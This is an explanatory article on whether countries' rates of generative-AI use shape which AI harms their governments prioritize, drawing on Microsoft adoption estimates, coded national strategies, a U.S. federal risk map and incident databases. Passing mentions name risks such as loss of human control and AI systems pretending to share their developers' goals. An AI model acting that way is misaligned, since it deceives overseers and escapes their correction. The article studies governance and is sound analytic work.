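# How a country's level of AI adoption shapes which AI harms its government prioritizes

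## AI adoption, AI harms and government priorities

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people in many ways, and no government gives every harm equal attention. Some governments legislate against deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos of real people). Some pay scientists to find out whether the most capable AI models could help a terrorist build a biological weapon. Many poorer governments spend little on either and ask other countries for computers, electricity and training. These differences are a subject of AI governance, the field that studies the laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. They matter because states that rank the dangers differently find it hard to agree on common rules.

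In individual countries, the level of AI use is often a poor guide to the government's priorities on AI harms, although wider use might be expected to expose more people to those harms and prompt a response. In the second quarter of 2026, 64.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in Singapore used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request), compared with 40.6% in South Korea, according to Microsoft figures reported in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026). Yet South Korea has the broader law, a general statute called the AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024. Singapore's government has relied on voluntary frameworks for AI in general and kept binding rules for particular abuses, such as deepfakes of election candidates.

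Ireland and Romania have the same AI rules despite very different levels of use. Misra, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, a 2025 technical paper from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, that use up to mid-2025 was 41.7% in Ireland and 15.3% in Romania. Both countries apply the European Union AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. China also counts against a simple link between adoption and regulation. Its binding rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, but more than two years later Misra and colleagues still put Chinese use at only 15.4%.

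### Terms

AI adoption means how widely a country's people, firms or public bodies use AI tools. The widest cross-country estimate, Microsoft's AI user share, covers only people. It is the estimated share of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in a given period. A country can have a high user share even if its ministries use hardly any AI, or a low one even if its government runs a vast face-recognition network.

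A government's harm priority is the rank it gives to a harm. Its strategies, laws, spending and diplomacy are evidence of that rank, but they can point to different rankings. Laws and budgets deserve more weight than lists of harms in strategies, because listing a harm takes a ministry little effort, whereas a statute needs a parliamentary majority and a regulator needs funding.

Near-term harms come from AI systems already in use, and include deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Frontier risks are severe, cross-border dangers from the most capable AI, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. Frontier risks will not necessarily come later than near-term harms. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so cybercrime can fall into either category. An attack counts as a frontier risk here only if it is very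 large and depends on the most capable models.

A binding rule has legal force, so a court or regulator can punish whoever breaks it. Strategies, guidelines and voluntary codes are non-binding, but they sometimes shape conduct, and governments often publish them as a first step towards law.

Developer states are those whose firms build the most capable AI models, chiefly the United States and China. User states mainly use AI built elsewhere. The difference is one of degree, because some other countries also build AI. The services that Misra and colleagues track include Mistral from France, CLOVA X from South Korea and GigaChat from Russia, though none of these makes its home country a rival to the United States or China.

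### Three explanations

According to the exposure explanation, governments prioritize the harms that AI use makes visible at home. People take up AI, some of them suffer or witness harm, the press and the courts pick up the cases, voters grow worried, and officials act. If so, a high-adoption government would rank near-term harms high and move towards binding rules as cases accumulate. A low-adoption government would say little about these harms and care more about getting access to AI. Frontier risks would rank low nearly everywhere, because few people anywhere have experienced them.

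Evidence against this account would include a low-adoption government that passes binding rules on deepfakes or biased decisions before many of its citizens use AI, or a government whose priorities stay the same while domestic AI use doubles. A defender could fairly reply that AI can harm people in countries where few use it. For example, a fraudster abroad can clone the voice of a pensioner's grandson, even if the pensioner has never used a chatbot. Adoption is therefore only a proxy for exposure, and a weak link between adoption and policy would undermine the claim about adoption more than the broader claim that governments respond to harms they can see.

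Policy can raise adoption as well as follow it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Microsoft gives three causes for South Korea's surge in use. The first is government action, in the form of the AI Basic Act, a national strategy committee and $1.2 billion for AI education. The second is better Korean-language models, with GPT-3.5 scoring 16 points on the national college entrance exam and GPT-5 a perfect 100. The third is a craze in April 2025 for images in the style of the Ghibli animation studio. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the highest use of any country, which Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* credits to early government commitment, investment and "regulatory pragmatism". If that is right, soft rules helped to produce the high use, and a researcher who found the two together could easily conclude that high use had led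 to soft rules. The exposure explanation requires use to rise before policy responds. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act at the end of 2024, when about a quarter of working-age people used generative AI, and most of the growth came afterwards.

The capacity explanation is that governments prioritize the harms their institutions can handle. Institutional capacity means the staff, expertise, money, regulators and courts that a state has for making and enforcing rules. It should affect both how far a government goes and which harms it picks. A country with a working data-protection authority will tend to treat AI as a privacy problem, because it already has staff who know how to open such a case. A country with no one able to test a model is unlikely to legislate on model testing. If this is right, a strong state would write binding rules whether its people use AI a lot or a little,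 and a weak state with many users would stop at strategies and guidelines. A weak state with few users would put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills, data and institutions.

Equally able governments that prioritize very different harms would be evidence against this account, as would a poorly staffed government that enforces detailed AI rules. Singapore and the European Union already seem to be equally able governments with different priorities, since Singapore's civil service is widely seen as able to run a general AI law. Researchers can measure capacity separately from AI use, for instance with the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on how they govern the technology.

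According to the interest explanation, governments prioritize the harms whose control serves their economic and political aims. If so, a developer state would resist strict domestic rules, which fall on its own leading firms, but would support controls on dangerous capabilities when the terms suit it, since these may also hold back rivals. A user state loses little by regulating foreign companies, so it could be strict about their chatbots and platforms, unless it hopes to attract their data centers. The level of adoption itself would matter little. A high-adoption state that promotes itself as a hub for AI investment would regulate lightly, and a low-adoption state would stress whatever harm strengthens its claim to a share of the technology.

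A government would provide evidence against the interest explanation if it imposed costly binding rules on its national champions and got nothing visible in return, or if it changed course after a domestic scandal over its industry's objections. The explanation is also harder to test than the other two, because almost any policy serves somebody and an analyst can always find an interest after the fact. A fair test requires listing a country's interests beforehand, based on factors such as the presence of frontier AI firms, export markets and investment plans, and then checking whether its priorities match them.

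For many countries, all three explanations lead to the same forecast. Under any of them, a rich European country with many AI users, competent regulators and few frontier firms to protect should regulate near-term harms. The explanations overlap partly because richer countries tend to have more AI users and can afford better regulators. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI user share and income per person (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). The explanations are therefore easier to tell apart in countries whose AI use is unusually high or low for their income. Jordan and Finland had nearly the same AI user share in the 2025 data, 25.4% and 25.6%, although Finland's income per person was about twelve times Jordan's. Japan was rich, but its share was 16.7%, not far above Brazil's.

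### How Microsoft estimates AI user share

Any such comparison is only as good as the adoption figure. Misra and colleagues define AI user share as a product of three terms:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a PC or tablet) × (a factor for mobile phones)

The researchers use telemetry, the anonymized usage records that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the owner opts out. They identify visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's own Copilot, DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They keep only people with at least 90 minutes of usage in a month, to remove sparse users who would lower the AI figure. Their wording is somewhat unclear, but the minutes seem to measure general activity rather than time with a chatbot, since the threshold would not serve that purpose otherwise.

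Next comes a correction for missing data. In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most people refuse to share telemetry. Where the rate of consent is below the world average, the researchers mix the country's own figure with the global one:

adjusted share = (c/C) × national share + (1 − c/C) × global share

c is the national consent rate and C is the world average. Suppose 40% of a country's observed Windows users use AI, the global share is 20%, and the country's consent rate is half the world average. The adjusted figure is then 30%.

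Then the researchers move from Windows users to everybody. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, which gives all such devices, and divide again by the working-age population. Call the result r. They rescale it so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1:

device factor = 0.9 × (r − lowest r) / (90th-percentile r − lowest r) + 0.1

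If the imaginary country has a factor of 0.8, its desktop share is 24%. To get the mobile share, the researchers multiply the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, taken from the web statistics firm StatCounter. If that ratio exceeds 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. With a ratio of 1.5, the mobile share is 36%. Adding the two shares would double-count people who use AI on both devices, so the researchers subtract the product of the shares, which assumes that using AI on a computer is independent of using it on a phone. The combined share is 24 + 36 − 8.6, or about 51%.

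That last assumption inflates the estimate, because people who use a chatbot on a computer are more likely than others to use one on a phone. If every desktop user in the example were also a mobile user, the true figure would be 36%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect a slight overestimate, but it could be larger in countries where phones dominate.

The researchers multiply the share by the population aged 15 to 64 to get a head count. For countries with fewer than two million people or too little traffic, they calculate a regional average. The 2025 paper covers 147 economies, 111 of which have their own estimates. Microsoft's later editions also list internet penetration as an adjustment.

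### The latest figures

Microsoft has since published updates, most recently on September 21 for the second quarter of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The first-quarter numbers below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). For the second quarter, the world and regional totals come from Nam, the top ten from RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), and the United States and Japan figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

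| AI user share | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
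| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The Global North here means the wealthy industrial countries, including South Korea, Japan and Israel, and the Global South means the developing ones. The gap in AI adoption between them grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. In relative terms, however, adoption grew slightly faster in the South than in the North in the latest quarter, by about 5.2% against 4.7%. Adoption also varies widely within the South. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported 23.1% for South Africa in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice Thailand's 12.4%.

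National averages understate AI use among people with internet access. When Misra and colleagues counted only this group, the share using AI rose from 12% to 34% in Zambia and from 10% to 33% in Pakistan. Across the 15 economies with the lowest internet penetration, 23% of connected people used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries with good data. A minister, a newspaper editor and most of their acquaintances in Lusaka have internet access, so a low-adoption government may be more familiar with AI harms than the national figure suggests.

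### Where the measure can go wrong

The estimates are weakest for countries with few Windows computers. These are mostly low-adoption countries, where testing the exposure explanation most requires good data. The researchers extrapolate from a small group of PC owners to a population that mostly uses phones, and the floor of 0.1 in the device factor keeps the result above zero regardless of actual use. They also pooled Nigeria, Ghana, Benin and Mali in the 2025 paper, giving all four the same figure of 8.71%, so it can't be used to test whether Nigeria's policies differ from Mali's because Nigerians use AI more.

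China's figures are a separate problem. Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited telemetry for Russia, Iran and, in part, China, and Our World in Data repeats the warning beside its chart of the figures in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The 2025 list of services includes DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but leaves out Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance that is one of the most popular in China. The estimate also depends on the period. The paper's country table puts China at 15.4%, using data that reach back to late 2024, while its three-month average shows use rising from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. China's real share is probably higher than either Microsoft figure.

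Mixing each European country's own figure with the global average lowers the estimates for high-use countries and raises them for low-use ones, so the real gap between, say, Ireland and Romania may be wider than the published one.

AI user share also doesn't measure how much each person uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice in a quarter counts the same as someone who delegates half of a day's work to it. Emotional dependence on chatbots and job losses to them depend on how heavily people use them, so two countries with the same user share may have quite different levels of these harms.

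Misra and colleagues checked their figures against outside data, with mixed results. They took high Google search interest in "ChatGPT" in Sri Lanka, Nepal and Pakistan as support for their finding of strong demand in developing countries. Pakistan's figures in their own table fit that finding, but Sri Lanka's are low, at 6.2% of all working-age people and 12.0% of connected ones. Their ranking agrees better with other organizations' indices at the top, where the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France also do well on several of them. The measure is good enough for comparing broad groups of countries, but differences of two or three points between neighbours mean little.

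### Other ways of counting

Adoption rates are far higher in surveys of firms. Misra and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 78% of organizations used AI in at least one business function. A company with ten thousand employees counts as using AI if its marketing team drafts advertisements with a chatbot. Such surveys also miss people who use AI at home, and they are of little use for measuring adoption in a country with few large firms.

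Surveys of workers come closer to measuring exposure. In a Bank of Korea survey of 16,342 employed people aged 18 to 64, conducted in August and September 2026, 66.5% said they use generative AI for work (송, 2026, *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*). Microsoft's figure for the country was 40.6%, partly because it covers all working-age people. Around 70% of working-age South Koreans have jobs, so 66.5% of workers is roughly 47% of working-age people, before adding students and others who use AI without a job. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between what people tell an interviewer and what their computers record, and from the few months between the two measurements. Despite these differences, both sources rank South Korea ahead of the United States, where 43% of workers use generative AI for work.

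Measuring adoption by web traffic can produce a very different ranking. When the World Bank ranked countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user, Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis came out on top. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users in very small populations produced that result.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, about three times Microsoft's worldwide share. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. A survey that asks whether people have ever used generative AI counts everyone who tried it once, while Microsoft counts people who used it in a particular period. Surveys also tend to reach people who are online and live in richer countries, whereas Microsoft's denominator includes hundreds of millions of people without an internet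 connection.

If 53% were a share of the world's population, it would mean more than four billion people. In its first *AI Diffusion Report*, from 2025, Microsoft counted over 1.2 billion people who had ever used AI, or about one in seven. The 53% is therefore better read as a share of the populations that surveys cover. Recent use is a better basis for comparing countries than whether people have ever used AI, since someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 has had little chance to experience its harms.

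### Using AI and building it

Counts of AI use do not show who builds the technology, so Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) uses three separate indices: one for the countries where the most advanced models appear, one for the infrastructure to build and run AI, and one for use. Countries' rankings differ across these measures. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* ranks the United States first in AI innovation but 21st in adoption. The country was still 21st in the second quarter of 2026, when its share of AI users was less than half that of the UAE. Misra and colleagues note that the United States uses less AI than its income would predict, and list public sentiment, education, workplace practice and regulation as possible reasons without testing them.

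China, the other main AI developer, had an estimated 195 million AI users in 2025, more than any other country, but they made up only a fifth of its working-age population. Norway and Ireland rank near the top in their rate of AI use but have no leading model of their own.

The United States can help show whether AI use at home or economic interests set a government's priorities. About a third of people there use AI, and in early 2026 the rate was less than one percentage point from those of Germany and Denmark. If use at home set priorities, the US government should have priorities similar to theirs. If economic interests did, its priorities should differ sharply, because the firms that strict rules would bind are mostly American.

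## Which harms strategies and laws name

Researchers usually compare the priorities of countries such as the United States, Germany and Denmark by studying their official strategies and laws. They mark which risks or aims each document mentions and treat the counts as a record of what each government puts first. The counts are a fair guide to what governments write about but a much poorer guide to what they will act on.

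### From text to numbers

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for a national AI strategy in 205 countries and found one in 95. They counted only documents that deal strictly with AI and cover the whole country, which excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI. They then dropped strategies that were not public or not in English, and kept both the old and new versions where a country had updated its strategy. This left 74 documents.

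Next the researcher needs a list of categories. Faveri and Bhasin built theirs while reading, which keeps the categories close to what governments write but can't reveal a harm that every government ignores. Other researchers start with an existing list of risks, so they can report when no document mentions one of them.

A person or a program then matches passages to categories. Faveri and Bhasin did this by hand, copying the supporting passage for each code into a spreadsheet and recording a 1 if the code was present and a 0 if not. Other researchers use topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and the researchers decide what each group is about. Many combine the two, as the review of earlier work in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) shows. The newest approach is to ask a large language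 model to read each document and score it.

Language models make it possible to code a thousand documents, but the results depend on which model is used. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) tested this at Japan's AI Safety Institute in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. They had five models compare one of ten policy documents, which included South Korea's AI Basic Act, with each of the other nine and score the similarity from 0 to 5 on 15 topics. The scores varied a lot between models, including on measures for labelling AI-generated content, the topic closest to deepfakes. Three human experts scored two of the pairs and mostly agreed to within about a point, while the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The test may understate how much the choice of model matters, because all five models scored passages that a single model had extracted.

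### The MIT and CSET map

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked with CSET and used a language model to sort the archive by risk. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 950 documents in a pilot. A report of the same title, published by the MIT AI Risk Repository in April 2026, extended the work to over 1,000.

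The model scores every document on each of 24 risks. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, a 2 means it discusses the risk in a few sentences without specific measures, and a 3 means it describes clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. Only text about the risk itself counts. Creating an oversight board, for example, does not count toward "governance failure" unless the law describes how oversight might fail.

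According to CSET, the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are too few to give much confidence in its scores on a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, is conducting a fuller validation. The initiative has already found that the model scores documents too highly when they contain language about governance, which probably inflates the count for governance failure in particular.

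In the 2026 results, the risks that appear in the most documents are security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents mention the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work and creativity, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. The first three of these were also the least covered in the pilot. The top of the list changed more, with lack of transparency falling from the pilot's top three to fifth. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the well-covered risks may be those that fit existing legal and technical frameworks.

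Most of the documents come from the United States, so the map can't show whether one country worries about a harm more than another does. It is better evidence about the United States alone. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) selects 684 U.S. federal documents, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It measures breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that receive the top score.

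| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 40% |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
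| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1% | 11% |

In their appendix, Hung and colleagues print the definition of cyberattacks and weapons beside the fraud label, and the definition of fraud beside the cyberattack label. If the labels are wrong rather than the definitions, the counts in the fraud and cyberattack rows should be swapped.

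These figures fit the exposure explanation badly. It predicts that frontier risks will rank low, yet more federal documents mention dangerous capabilities than unfair discrimination, which ordinary Americans are far more likely to have encountered. Few documents mention loss of control, but few mention damage to jobs either. The 251 documents on competitive races fit the interest explanation better, since American firms lead the race, although only 41 of them set out detailed measures against its dangers. Security also dominates by sector, with 415 documents mentioning national security and 93 mentioning finance.

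Hung and colleagues compared the documents with the views of 272 experts as well. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the attention each sector receives:

divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1)/4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Experts gave finance the highest possible rating for fraud, 5, which rescales to 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 0.8. Most sectors have a positive divergence because no sector could appear in every document, so only the ranking of sectors is very meaningful. Finance has the widest gap in attention of all, but this doesn't prove that the sector lacks rules, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws and a great deal of general financial law applies to American banks.

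The counts also give every document equal weight. One of the enacted documents is a section of a flood-forecasting act that creates research fellowships in hydrology and lists AI as a possible topic. It counts as much as a major executive order.

### National strategies

Strategies, unlike the MIT map, allow comparisons between countries, but they rarely mention specific harms. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support AI research, 68 commit to ethical AI use and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Human rights is a goal in 23 and national security in 15. Fewer than 30 concentrate on laws and regulation. A government that commits to "ethical use" may have biased hiring software in mind, or face recognition, or nothing specific. Privacy and transparency, which often appear under the same heading, come a little closer to naming a harm.

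The dates are a bigger problem for the exposure explanation than the vagueness is. Going by Faveri and Bhasin's publication years, 51 of the 74 strategies came out before 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The governments behind those 51 may have been reacting to older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring, but not to the mass use of chatbots. Comparing the strategies with Microsoft's AI user share would match priorities to a level of use that came years later.

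Antoine and Chalmers avoided part of this problem in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026) by using only each country's latest strategy. The article, published on the London School of Economics site *LSE Business Review*, covers 56 countries and draws on x.Machina, a database of AI policies that the two co-founded. They scored each text on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, judging meaning rather than counting keywords, and then grouped countries with similar profiles.

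The four groups found in the texts do not match the American model led by innovation, European model led by regulation and Chinese model led by the state into which commentators often sort governments. The largest group leans towards ethics and regulation and includes France and Germany, but also Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and South Korea. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden are in a growth-oriented group with the United States, Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. China shares a group with India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia, whose strategies stress the economy and public services. The smallest group consists of Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates, whose strategies touch only lightly on all eight themes.

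A country's place on the map depends partly on which document represents it. Antoine and Chalmers use the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and they point out that the government's thinner legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere. They don't report checking their scores against human readers' judgments. Because none of the eight themes is a harm, the study shows how much a government writes about governing AI but doesn't identify which harms it wants to prevent.

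An older analysis of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 grouped countries more neatly. It averaged the results of hand-coding the functions each government took on and running a topic model over the same texts. China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several formerly communist European countries emphasized state-led development of AI. Most of the European Union members in the sample, along with Norway, Mexico and Uruguay, emphasized control. The United States, Britain, Singapore and Ireland were among those that emphasized promotion by the private sector. Some of these differences were slight. Australia's strategy, for example, split evenly among the three themes when coded by hand. The newer study groups South Korea with Germany and France instead of China, but the two studies used different documents and methods, so the change may have little to do with South Korea itself.

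### Laws and other instruments

Laws are more specific than strategies. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, written for the Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, Fritz and Giardini (2024) read 11 AI rulebooks from the European Union, the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Argentina paragraph by paragraph. They tagged each provision with one of more than 70 types of requirement and assigned each type to one of the five AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

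In an April 2024 comparison of seven jurisdictions, accountability made up over 40% of the requirements in the EU AI Act and over 30% in the American texts. Fairness made up more than 30% of China's requirements, the highest share for fairness in the comparison. Transparency was more prominent in the other jurisdictions, at over a quarter. Safety made up about a fifth across jurisdictions. If governments tightened safety rules as more of their people used AI, that share should vary more, though seven jurisdictions are too few to be sure. Some of the texts, including South Korea's, were still drafts at the time.

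A principle such as safety can cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a biological weapon. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent instruments against a finer list of 29 risks in eight groups. They include voluntary frameworks, international declarations and AI companies' safety policies, as well as laws such as the EU AI Act. An instrument scores 0 on a risk if it omits it, 1 if it mentions it only in a preamble or statement of principle, 2 if it sets specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties or an oversight body back them up.

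The average score over all 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. Of the scores for the eight groups, 58% were 0, 30% were 1, and only 2% were 3. Almost all the 3s were in the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The low average is partly due to the scoring design, since an instrument with one narrow purpose scores 0 on everything else, however well it handles its own subject.

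Frontier risks scored comparatively high. The alignment and control group, which concerns whether AI systems do what people intend, had the highest average at 1.04, while economic risks had the lowest at 0.30. But the high scores came from companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to more capable models, scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict. Google DeepMind's equivalent had the same scores. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict. On economic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and DeepMind's scored 0.

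Franklin chose the instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which raises those scores. The scores are also one person's judgment, although the underlying excerpts are public. The gap between the companies and the EU is still large enough to matter. Much of the detailed text on frontier risks is not binding and comes from the firms that create the risks, so a country can appear to have well-developed frontier rules when its government has written none. The instruments barely cover some dangers, including AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals and emergencies that cross borders.

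Franklin concludes that the attention a risk receives depends on what institutions can already do about it rather than on how large it is. Developers already know how to test a model, whereas protecting workers from automation would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. This applies the capacity explanation to risks instead of countries. It may also explain why privacy and security rank high in the American counts, since officials have dealt with both for decades.

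### What a mention is worth

All these studies treat a mention of a harm as a sign of concern, but a government can easily name a harm without acting on it. For every risk, fewer than half of the federal documents that mention it received the top score for detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may keep rules loose on purpose so that they can adapt, or that the mention may be symbolic, but a reader can't tell which from the text alone. Their collection also includes bills that Congress never passed, and some of the bills that did pass took well over a year.

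Governments also borrow from one another. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies closely follow the African Union's continental strategy in goals, methods and principles, and they suspect that governments with few AI specialists use it as a template. If they are right, a harm named in such a strategy may reflect the worries of the people who drafted the continental text and reveal little about the country. Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, however. Officials may have faced the same problem or drawn on the same small vocabulary, as *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) notes in its study of the public lists in which governments record their own AI systems. To show copying, a researcher needs evidence of contact, such as a borrowed template or a shared adviser. African strategies do share an emphasis on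 development, and their discussion of safety mostly concerns near-term harms, as *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found.

When researchers record only whether a strategy mentions a harm, longer strategies seem to cover more harms. Suppose that each page of a strategy has a 2% chance of mentioning deepfakes in passing. A 20-page strategy then has a 33% chance of counting as covering deepfakes (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a 100-page strategy has an 87% chance, even if both governments care equally about them. Rich countries with large ministries can write long strategies, and they also tend to have more AI users. A researcher who compared raw mentions with adoption could easily find a link caused by document length. Fritz and Giardini's method guards against this by measuring what share of a text's requirements goes to each principle.

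The harms an AI strategy leaves out can be as misleading a guide to a government's priorities as the harms it names. A government may see no reason to name a harm that a general fraud or privacy law already covers. Other governments just haven't addressed the harm yet. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution summary of a meeting of officials and experts, reports that one speaker distinguished real disagreement among governments from differences that appear when they move in the same direction at different speeds. Others at the meeting asked for shared definitions, partly because the meanings of "safety" and "security" keep shifting.

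### Coverage and AI use

None of these studies relates the harms a government names to how widely its people use AI. Hung and colleagues come closest, in a remark about American sectors. They note that hotels and restaurants adopt AI slowly and hardly appear in federal documents, and suggest that slow adoption makes rules seem less urgent. They did not test this idea with adoption data, and finance, which is not a slow adopter, also gets little coverage in the same documents.

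A rough comparison is possible by setting Antoine and Chalmers' groups beside the figures from Misra and colleagues for the first half of 2025.

| Group in Antoine and Chalmers | AI user share of some members |
|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation | France 40.9%, South Korea 25.9% |
| Growth-oriented | Ireland 41.7%, United Kingdom 36.4%, United States 26.3% |
| Economy and public services | Singapore 58.6%, Japan 16.7%, China 15.4% |
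| Light on all themes | United Arab Emirates 59.4%, Finland 25.6% |

At the level of these themes, the strategies do not group by AI adoption. The two countries with the highest use are in different groups, and each shares its group with countries where use is far lower. Malawi is in the same group as the United Arab Emirates, although Misra and colleagues found low use across sub-Saharan Africa. A sample of ten countries is too small to prove much, and the themes are too broad to show whether a government prioritizes a specific harm such as deepfakes or biological weapons.

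A proper test would compare documents of the same type from many countries against a fixed list of harms, scoring how deeply each document covers a harm as well as whether it mentions it. It would also need data on each country's AI use before its document came out, and would have to control for national income and document length. Much of the material already exists, since the x.Machina data are public and Microsoft publishes its estimates by country. The main gap is early data on AI use, because Microsoft's series starts only in 2025 and most of the strategies are older.

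## From use to visible harm and public concern

Nobody can yet test directly whether adoption changes what governments write, but researchers can check each step of the exposure explanation, from use to incidents, news reports, public worry and law. They know a fair amount about how incidents are recorded and how worried people are, but much less about whether wider use in a country produces more incidents there or how worry becomes law.

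### How incidents reach a database

Most of the figures come from two databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, often from the press, and human editors check whether AI was involved enough for each one to qualify. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds far more cases because its software scans news in several languages and picks them out automatically.

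According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, after staying below 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor found 435 in January 2026 alone. Recorded incidents have risen along with AI use, as the exposure explanation predicts, but much faster. The AIID's count grew by 55% in a year, while Microsoft's estimate of the share of people worldwide who use AI grew by less than a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Existing users may be relying on AI more heavily, or journalists may have learned to look for AI's role in incidents. A survey of organizations by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives both ideas some support. The share of organizations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organizations the share with three to five incidents rose from 30%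 to 50%.

Readers cannot tell from these totals which countries suffer most. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a series of filters whose biases multiply. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. Suppose a case in the United States has an 80% chance of passing each of the five filters and a similar case in a poorer country has a 50% chance. About 33 of every 100 American cases would reach the database (0.8⁵), but only 3 of every 100 from the poorer country (0.5⁵).

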